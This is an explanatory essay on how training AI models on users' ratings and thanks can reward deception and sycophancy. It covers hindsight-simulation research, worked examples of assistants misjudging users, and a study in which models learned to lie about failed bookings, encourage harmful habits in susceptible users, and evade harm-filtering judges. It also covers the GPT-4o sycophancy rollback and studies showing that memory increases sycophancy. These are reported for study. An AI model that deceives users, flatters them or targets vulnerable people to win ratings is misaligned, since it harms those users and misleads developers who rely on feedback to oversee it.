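Users discover some of their mistakes later. A customer may be delighted with a shopping assistant today and find out next week that the television lacks the promised resolution. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for feedback only after the evaluator has seen the consequences. Because real consequences are slow to appear, and exposing people to bad ones raises ethical problems, they use simulated consequences instead.

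In the experiments, a chatbot helped a simulated customer, played by a larger language model, choose among three products. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it before buying one or none. The customer then compared the service at two shops, either right after deciding or after learning how the purchase turned out. The researchers trained the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

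The true benefit to the customer was −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product. Satisfaction also ranges from −1 to 1. The results below use two training methods, PPO and DPO. DPO learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. "Partial" hindsight revealed some information about the outcome, and "full" hindsight revealed all of it.

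| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (PPO) | True benefit (PPO) | Satisfaction (DPO) | True benefit (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The chatbot trained with immediate feedback earned almost perfect ratings but left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none in the shop did. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that none of the televisions met the requirement.

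Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A company collecting ratings at the end of each chat would have seen no real difference between the two. This was a small test with pre-written replies and ten shopping scenarios, and the researchers told participants what they needed to buy.

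The method works only if evaluators see enough of the consequences. Liang and colleagues prove that, when feedback covers *N* steps after the interaction, the measured difference between two policies is within

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*_max − *r*_min)/(1 − γ)

of the true difference, where *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the error can be as large as 6.3 after 10 steps but is at most 0.09 after 50.

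### If the simulated outcome is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation helps. But their proof assumes true outcomes, and their main experiments simulated only the customer, who learned true facts about the product. These results therefore don't show what happens when the predicted consequences are wrong.

A simple case suggests that random errors do limited harm. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and the feedback is 0. If it lies, the customer buys a television, and the simulation wrongly reports that the purchase was fine with probability *e*. The average feedback for the lie is *e* − (1 − *e*) = 2*e* − 1, which is below 0 if the simulation is wrong less than half the time.

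Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. A simulation might be right about 95% of televisions but always wrong about one brand. Lying about that brand would then get a reward of 1 every time, and training would make the lie more common. The assistant and the simulation are likely to share such errors if the same language model fills both roles. If the model has wrongly learned that a television has 8K resolution, it will also predict a happy customer.

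Hindsight also has limits when the outcomes are real. When the airline charges a traveller, she will discover that the assistant didn't cancel her flight, but a programmer may never discover a security hole that nobody exploits. Liang and colleagues also treat users' preferences as fixed, so waiting for the outcome wouldn't help if the assistant has talked a programmer out of wanting tests.

### When users need to see more

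Developers who interpret feedback better can avoid treating thanks for the assistant's effort as approval of the result. When approval rests on a false belief, as with the robot hand, they can also credit it to what the user thought happened. To do this, they need to know what the user believed and be able to tell from the user's other reactions how much each feature matters.

In the second case, developers also need to know what really happened. The customer's request shows that she wants her flights cancelled, and the database shows whether they are. Even if a model interprets her thanks accurately, they can't replace the database. An assistant should therefore learn what customers want from what they say, but use the records to check what it achieved.

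Interpreting feedback doesn't help when users care about a feature but never believe they have seen it. Someone has to show it to them at least once, for instance by pointing out a security hole in a program and asking for a new rating. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few labor-intensive evaluations in which people see everything with many easier ones in which they don't. They also suggest letting people question the assistant about what it did, though this works only if developers can get it to answer truthfully.

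Showing users more of everything has a drawback, as the long installation log did. A line saying that one of three flights is still booked would help the customer more than a transcript of every database query. But if the assistant writes that line, training on her reaction can reward it for making its work look good, so it is safer to generate the line directly from the database. When users can't judge the work even after seeing all of it, as with a long mathematical proof, developers need an expert or a proof-checking program.

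## How the assistant's model of the user shapes the feedback

An assistant can misjudge its user, just as the airline customer misjudged the assistant by thanking it for cancellations it hadn't made, and the user's reactions may do little to correct the mistake. Assistants build a model of the user from the wording of a request, from earlier conversations and, in some products, from stored memories, and they choose their answers partly from that model. The user reacts only to the answer they see, so nobody learns how the same person would have reacted to a different one.

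The assistant's model of the user can make feedback misleading in two ways. The assistant may guess wrongly about a user but receive enough polite thanks that it keeps guessing the same way. Training may also teach it to recognise users who reward bad answers and to give bad answers only to them. The first case is simpler because it involves no manipulation.

### A wrong guess that earns thanks

Suppose an assistant can answer simply or technically, and its users are either novices or experts. In this invented example, the following shares of users say thanks:

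| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple answer | 80% | 70% |
| Technical answer | 30% | 95% |

The assistant knows these figures but doesn't know which kind of user it has. If *b* is the probability it gives to "novice", the chance of thanks is

0.8*b* + 0.7(1 − *b*) = 0.7 + 0.1*b* for a simple answer, and

0.3*b* + 0.95(1 − *b*) = 0.95 − 0.65*b* for a technical one.

The technical answer is more likely to be thanked only when *b*, the assistant's probability that the user is a novice, is below one third. When *b* is 80%, the assistant's estimated chance of thanks is 78% for a simple answer and 43% for a technical one, so it answers simply.

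Now suppose the user is an expert. The odds of "novice" start at 4 to 1, and Bayes' rule multiplies them by how much likelier the reaction is from a novice than from an expert:

| What happens | Odds multiplied by | Confidence in "novice" goes from 80% to |
|---|---|---|
| Simple answer, thanks | 0.80/0.70 ≈ 1.14 | 82% |
| Simple answer, no thanks | 0.20/0.30 ≈ 0.67 | 73% |
| Technical answer, thanks | 0.30/0.95 ≈ 0.32 | 56% |
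| Technical answer, no thanks | 0.70/0.05 = 14 | 98% |

The assistant will change course once the odds fall below 1 to 2, an eightfold drop. But the expert says thanks for 70% of the simple answers, and each of those thanks makes the assistant slightly surer of its mistake. The other 30% push harder in the right direction, so the average change in the logarithm of the odds is only just negative:

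0.7 × log(0.80/0.70) + 0.3 × log(0.20/0.30) ≈ −0.028

Since log 8 is about 2.08, the assistant needs about 74 exchanges on average. The exact figure is nearer 80 because the last step usually takes the odds past the threshold. Two technical answers would be enough if the user thanked the assistant for both, since the odds would fall from 4 to 1.26 and then to 0.40. The assistant never gets this evidence because it never gives a technical answer.

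The log of this conversation shows no obvious problem. The expert approves of 70% of the answers, not far below the 78% that the assistant expected, and a developer would need about a hundred exchanges to be fairly sure that the gap wasn't due to chance. The log also doesn't show that the expert would have approved of 95% of technical answers.

If experts thanked the assistant for simple answers exactly as often as novices do, it could not use thanks to tell them apart. It does even worse if it underestimates how often experts say thanks. Suppose 80% of novices and 70% of experts say thanks for a simple answer, but the assistant assumes that only 50% of experts do. Each thank-you multiplies its odds that the user is a novice by 1.6, and each silence multiplies them by 0.4. When the user is an expert, the natural logarithm of those odds rises by an average of 0.054 per simple answer, so the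 longer she talks to the assistant, the surer it becomes that she is a novice.

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to try a technical answer now and then. If it is 80% sure the user is a novice, one try reduces the expected number of thank-yous by 0.35. If the user is an expert, better answers would then add 0.25 per exchange, but the chance of that is only 20%, so the expected gain is 0.05 per exchange. Even if a single try settled the question, it would take seven more exchanges to make up the loss. Training only on the next reaction doesn't reward this later gain. Developers could make the assistant answer technically at random one time in twenty, which would more than halve the expert's wait but would sometimes annoy novices.

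The assistant can learn what the user wants even more easily by asking, or from a user who types "you can skip the basics". The problem is therefore worst where the assistant learns from thumbs ratings and silence, and mildest in chats where people say what they want. The example is only a calculation, so we can't infer from it how often real assistants have this problem.

### Training on feedback from susceptible users

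The best-known evidence of learned targeting comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They wanted to know whether training on thumbs-ups would teach a language model what they call feedback gaming, which means raising its ratings in ways that don't serve the user. They built four simulated settings:

- **Therapy talk:** a user describes a temptation, such as drinking or theft, and wants encouragement.
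- **Booking assistance:** a user asks for a flight, hotel, table or event ticket. The booking tool returns an error, which the user can't see.
- **Action advice:** a user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as gambling. If the user goes ahead, the experience is pleasant and the later ratings rise.
- **Political questions:** a user reveals a political opinion while asking about an issue.

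The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations, so the model never started from the same one twice. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model on both with KTO, which, unlike the usual RLHF, doesn't need two answers to the same request. Then they repeated the process with the updated model.

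The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and behaved well almost everywhere. That changed after only a few rounds of training in which every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. In therapy conversations, the model came to encourage violence, theft and drug use. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell, the trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid being caught. When helping with bookings, it told users that failed bookings had gone through. The same training had similar effects on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

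### Two users in a hundred

Most people wouldn't give positive feedback to a therapist who encouraged them to steal, so the researchers made the therapy setting more realistic. They split the simulated users into a susceptible group, who rewarded such encouragement, and a larger group, who rewarded good advice. The assistant's memory held a short background note on each user. For susceptible users, the note described traits such as trusting the chatbot's advice even when it seemed questionable.

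Williams and colleagues found that even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In one example, the same trained model treats two users quite differently, though they differ only in their listed character traits.

Training can favour targeted encouragement even when only 2% of users are susceptible to it. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouraging everybody changes the average rating by 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.88, so training would quickly eliminate that policy. Encouraging only the susceptible users changes it by 0.02 × 3 = +0.06. The gain is tiny, but nothing offsets it, so a sufficiently thorough optimiser will find this policy, and the developer will see average satisfaction rise slightly.

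The policy raises ratings only if the model can distinguish susceptible users from others. With these numbers, encouragement raises the expected rating when the probability that the user is susceptible is above 50%. If 2% of users are susceptible, a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to raise the probability that far. A detailed memory of the user might be strong enough evidence, but a vague impression of gullibility wouldn't be.

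Williams and colleagues then varied the cues, with susceptible users now making up half the population. In one version, the background notes didn't mention gullibility, but susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the gullible traits. The researchers suggest that calling someone gullible may have made the model more careful at first. In another version, there were no notes, and the opening messages revealed little about the user. The model struggled to tell the groups apart when it could reply only once, but had no trouble when it could reply twice.

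In the hardest version, both groups of users started with identical messages, so the model could learn about them only from how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. It was therefore distinguishing between the two groups, though inaccurately. The researchers expect the error rates to depend on how common susceptible users are, as the calculation above also implies.

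A particular danger of user feedback is that a model can learn to target specific people. Paid annotators can be exploited too, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Why safety training and model judges helped less than hoped

As a first remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This made little difference in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. The likely reason is that learning to refuse the dangerous requests in a safety dataset doesn't conflict with learning to encourage a user whose profile describes him as trusting the model completely.

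They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. In three versions, they gave the judge a plain instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth, they used the conversations it rejected as negative examples, as in Cursor's fix for invalid tool calls. The judges often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the scale with negative examples didn't produce the sum of their benefits.

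In therapy talk and political questions, the judges removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that they had passed. In booking assistance, the judges stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. It learned this even though the judges could see the tool's error message and had been instructed to count hiding errors from the user as deception.

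Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Training on user feedback often left scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark unchanged. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores of models that were still harmful in therapy conversations, which could reassure a developer who relied on benchmarks.

The researchers also let a model trained on therapy conversations reason privately before it replied. Its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers warn that this reasoning may not reflect what actually produces the answer, so it can't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone. The result does suggest that developers can't rely on reasoning to stop a model from repeating behaviour that training has rewarded.

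A more promising check is to keep the request the same and change only the user's profile. If the assistant tells an independent user to stop smoking but a trusting user to keep smoking, something is wrong. But developers would need to run this check on situations like those in training, since Williams and colleagues found that general-purpose prompts can miss the behaviour completely.

### What simulated users leave open

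No real people gave feedback in these experiments, and the researchers concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and users who take up gambling always enjoy it. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so travellers never came back to complain after discovering at the airport that they had no booking. Real complaints like this would arrive late, but they would count against lying. The researchers also tried rewarding conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to show whether longer horizons make the manipulation worse.

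The simulator's instructions largely determined which users would reward encouragement, so the results also depend on an assumption about how people behave. Yan and colleagues' comparison of simulators is a reason for caution here. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small minority of real users to give feedback like this, which is plausible. But the argument also requires those users to press the button often enough and to be recognisable.

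They cite evidence from real people in a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF taught models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. The study supports the claim that training on human approval can produce deception, but its evaluators were not users whom the model could single out. Kongsilp's later simulations, in which customers' thanks reinforced the model's behavior on tasks it had failed, similarly support the booking result but not the targeting result.

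Later evidence from real users mostly concerns the premise that people reward answers that are bad for them, and supports it fairly well. It reveals much less about whether training on their feedback produces targeting at a commercial scale. I would therefore treat the 2% result as showing that ordinary training can produce such a policy, not as an estimate of how often it does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

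The clearest case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

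The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

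It is easy to see how harmless changes could add up to this. Suppose the main reward prefers a frank answer to a flattering one by 4 points, and each of three changes adds 1.5 points to the flattering answer. Any two of them leave the frank answer ahead by a point, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by half a point. Testing the changes one at a time would reveal nothing. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account gives no weights.)

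OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before deployment measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions instead and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests counted thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, so, like Cursor's A/B test, they partly measured what training had rewarded.

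OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the week of the rollback, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says that the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change would help with flattery that users tire of, but it would help less where the assistant has changed users' minds.

OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy "in some cases", but added that "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". Neither account suggests that the model had learned to pick out susceptible users. The case shows that a reward based on user feedback can contribute to sycophancy in a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and that favourable A/B tests may not reveal it. Because OpenAI released several changes at once, the case can't show how much of the shift came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down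 ratings.

### Do people reward harmful agreement?

Experiments can isolate people's liking for agreement from everything else in an update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two. In one, 804 people imagined being in a conflict where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI's response that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers assigned the assistant's stance at random.

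In the live experiment, people whose assistant took their side trusted it more, rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The hypothetical conflicts produced the same pattern, with larger effects on people's judgement of themselves.

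The researchers told one version of the assistant to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap in ratings could therefore come from people's dislike of a harsh assistant, and a balanced one might have scored closer to the flattering one.

An expanded version of the study appeared in *Science* in March 2026. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that it covered 2,405 participants in three experiments, and that the effect persisted even when the response had a more machine-like tone or people were told that an AI had written it. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* adds that participants were equally likely to call the agreeable and disagreeable assistants objective. If people can't tell that an assistant is simply agreeing with them, they can't correct for that when they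 rate the assistant.

These experiments don't involve a user model. The assistant's stance was in effect random and did not depend on the user. The experiments show that people like agreement and that agreement can make them behave worse, which is enough to make ratings a biased reward even for an assistant that knows nothing about its users.

Field data suggest the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that others were persecuting them, declare a user's partner toxic, or write the exact messages for them to send to an ex. Severe cases were rare in 1.5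 million ordinary conversations. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations did on average. The pattern was similar across topics.

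Where there were signs that harm had already happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average. Approval was well below average among users who had apparently acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. Sharma and colleagues explain that these users often expressed regret. In one typical case, a person sent a message drafted by Claude and then felt it "wasn't me". The method partly accounts for the low ratings, because the researchers also used regret as one of the signs to find these cases. Still, the contrast makes sense, because people can mark an answer down once they see that it has hurt them, while someone who still holds the false belief has no reason to.

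These data come only from users who chose to rate, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. People who bring their dilemmas to Claude may be more generous raters, and most had asked for the verdict or script they got. The finding is therefore weaker evidence that people prefer such answers than a randomised experiment would provide, but it comes from real use. It doesn't show that Claude had a model of which users would welcome such answers.

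Another test suggests that developers needn't pass this preference on to the assistant. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. Raw thumbs ratings would probably have favoured disempowering answers more. But a reward model that is neutral about such answers wouldn't correct a tendency towards them that came from elsewhere in training.

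### Memory and sycophancy

To show how an assistant's model of the user affects its answers, researchers have to vary what the assistant knows about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) did this with 38 American students, who used a study chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which online readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that this person had done anything wrong.

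Each model answered without any context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile distilled from that history. The last two columns give the change in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With the conversation history | With the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
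| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

The models may have become more agreeable partly for reasons other than what they knew about the student. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the conversation history didn't. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. Some models also became more agreeable after reading unrelated conversations of the same length, with no information about the student. The increase was 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini, so a good part of the conversation history's effect on these two models may have come from its length.

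In a second task, which gives cleaner evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's history. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their own politics, and judged how well the model had guessed their views. Having the history made no reliable difference overall. But when the model had guessed accurately, students rated its explanations about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to their own views than when it couldn't tell what those views were.

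The effect depends on what the assistant inferred about the user, as expected if it relies on a user model. But the sample is small, and the students whose politics were easy to guess may have differed in other ways. Slanting an explanation towards someone's politics also isn't always bad for them. Nobody trained a model on these ratings, so the study shows how a user model changes the answers, but not whether training on the feedback would make them more slanted.

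Three benchmarks from 2026 examine memory more closely. *PersistBench* compares the same requests with and without stored memories, and reports that all five models tested were substantially less sycophantic without them, though they still failed about 30% of the time on average. The judge had access to the user's memories even when the model didn't, so it may have counted some accidental agreement as sycophancy.

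*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that language models agreed with users' mistakes more often when they worked from memories extracted from earlier chats than when they reread the chats themselves. It tested five models with three memory systems on simulated conversations in which users had expressed a misconception. The extraction step itself accounted for a substantial part of the increase. One plausible explanation is that a summary keeps the user's belief but drops the discussion around it, including any correction from the assistant.

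These experiments and the results of Jain and colleagues go further than OpenAI's cautious 2025 statement. They show that memory can increase sycophancy in many models, although GPT 5.1's results suggest that it doesn't have to. The experiments used memory systems built or chosen for research, so they don't establish what happened in ChatGPT.

An assistant with a good memory could also get stuck in a wrong guess for longer. If the assistant that was 80% sure of "novice" saves that guess to memory as the plain fact "the user is a novice", a later conversation might start at 99%. The expert would then need about 188 exchanges to reverse the guess instead of 74, or five technical answers that they thank the assistant for instead of two. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) is therefore useful because it tests whether an assistant can ignore, limit or update a memory as well as use it. It would also help to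 store the evidence ("asked for a simple explanation of tax codes in March") and leave the conclusion open, so that later reactions could still change it.
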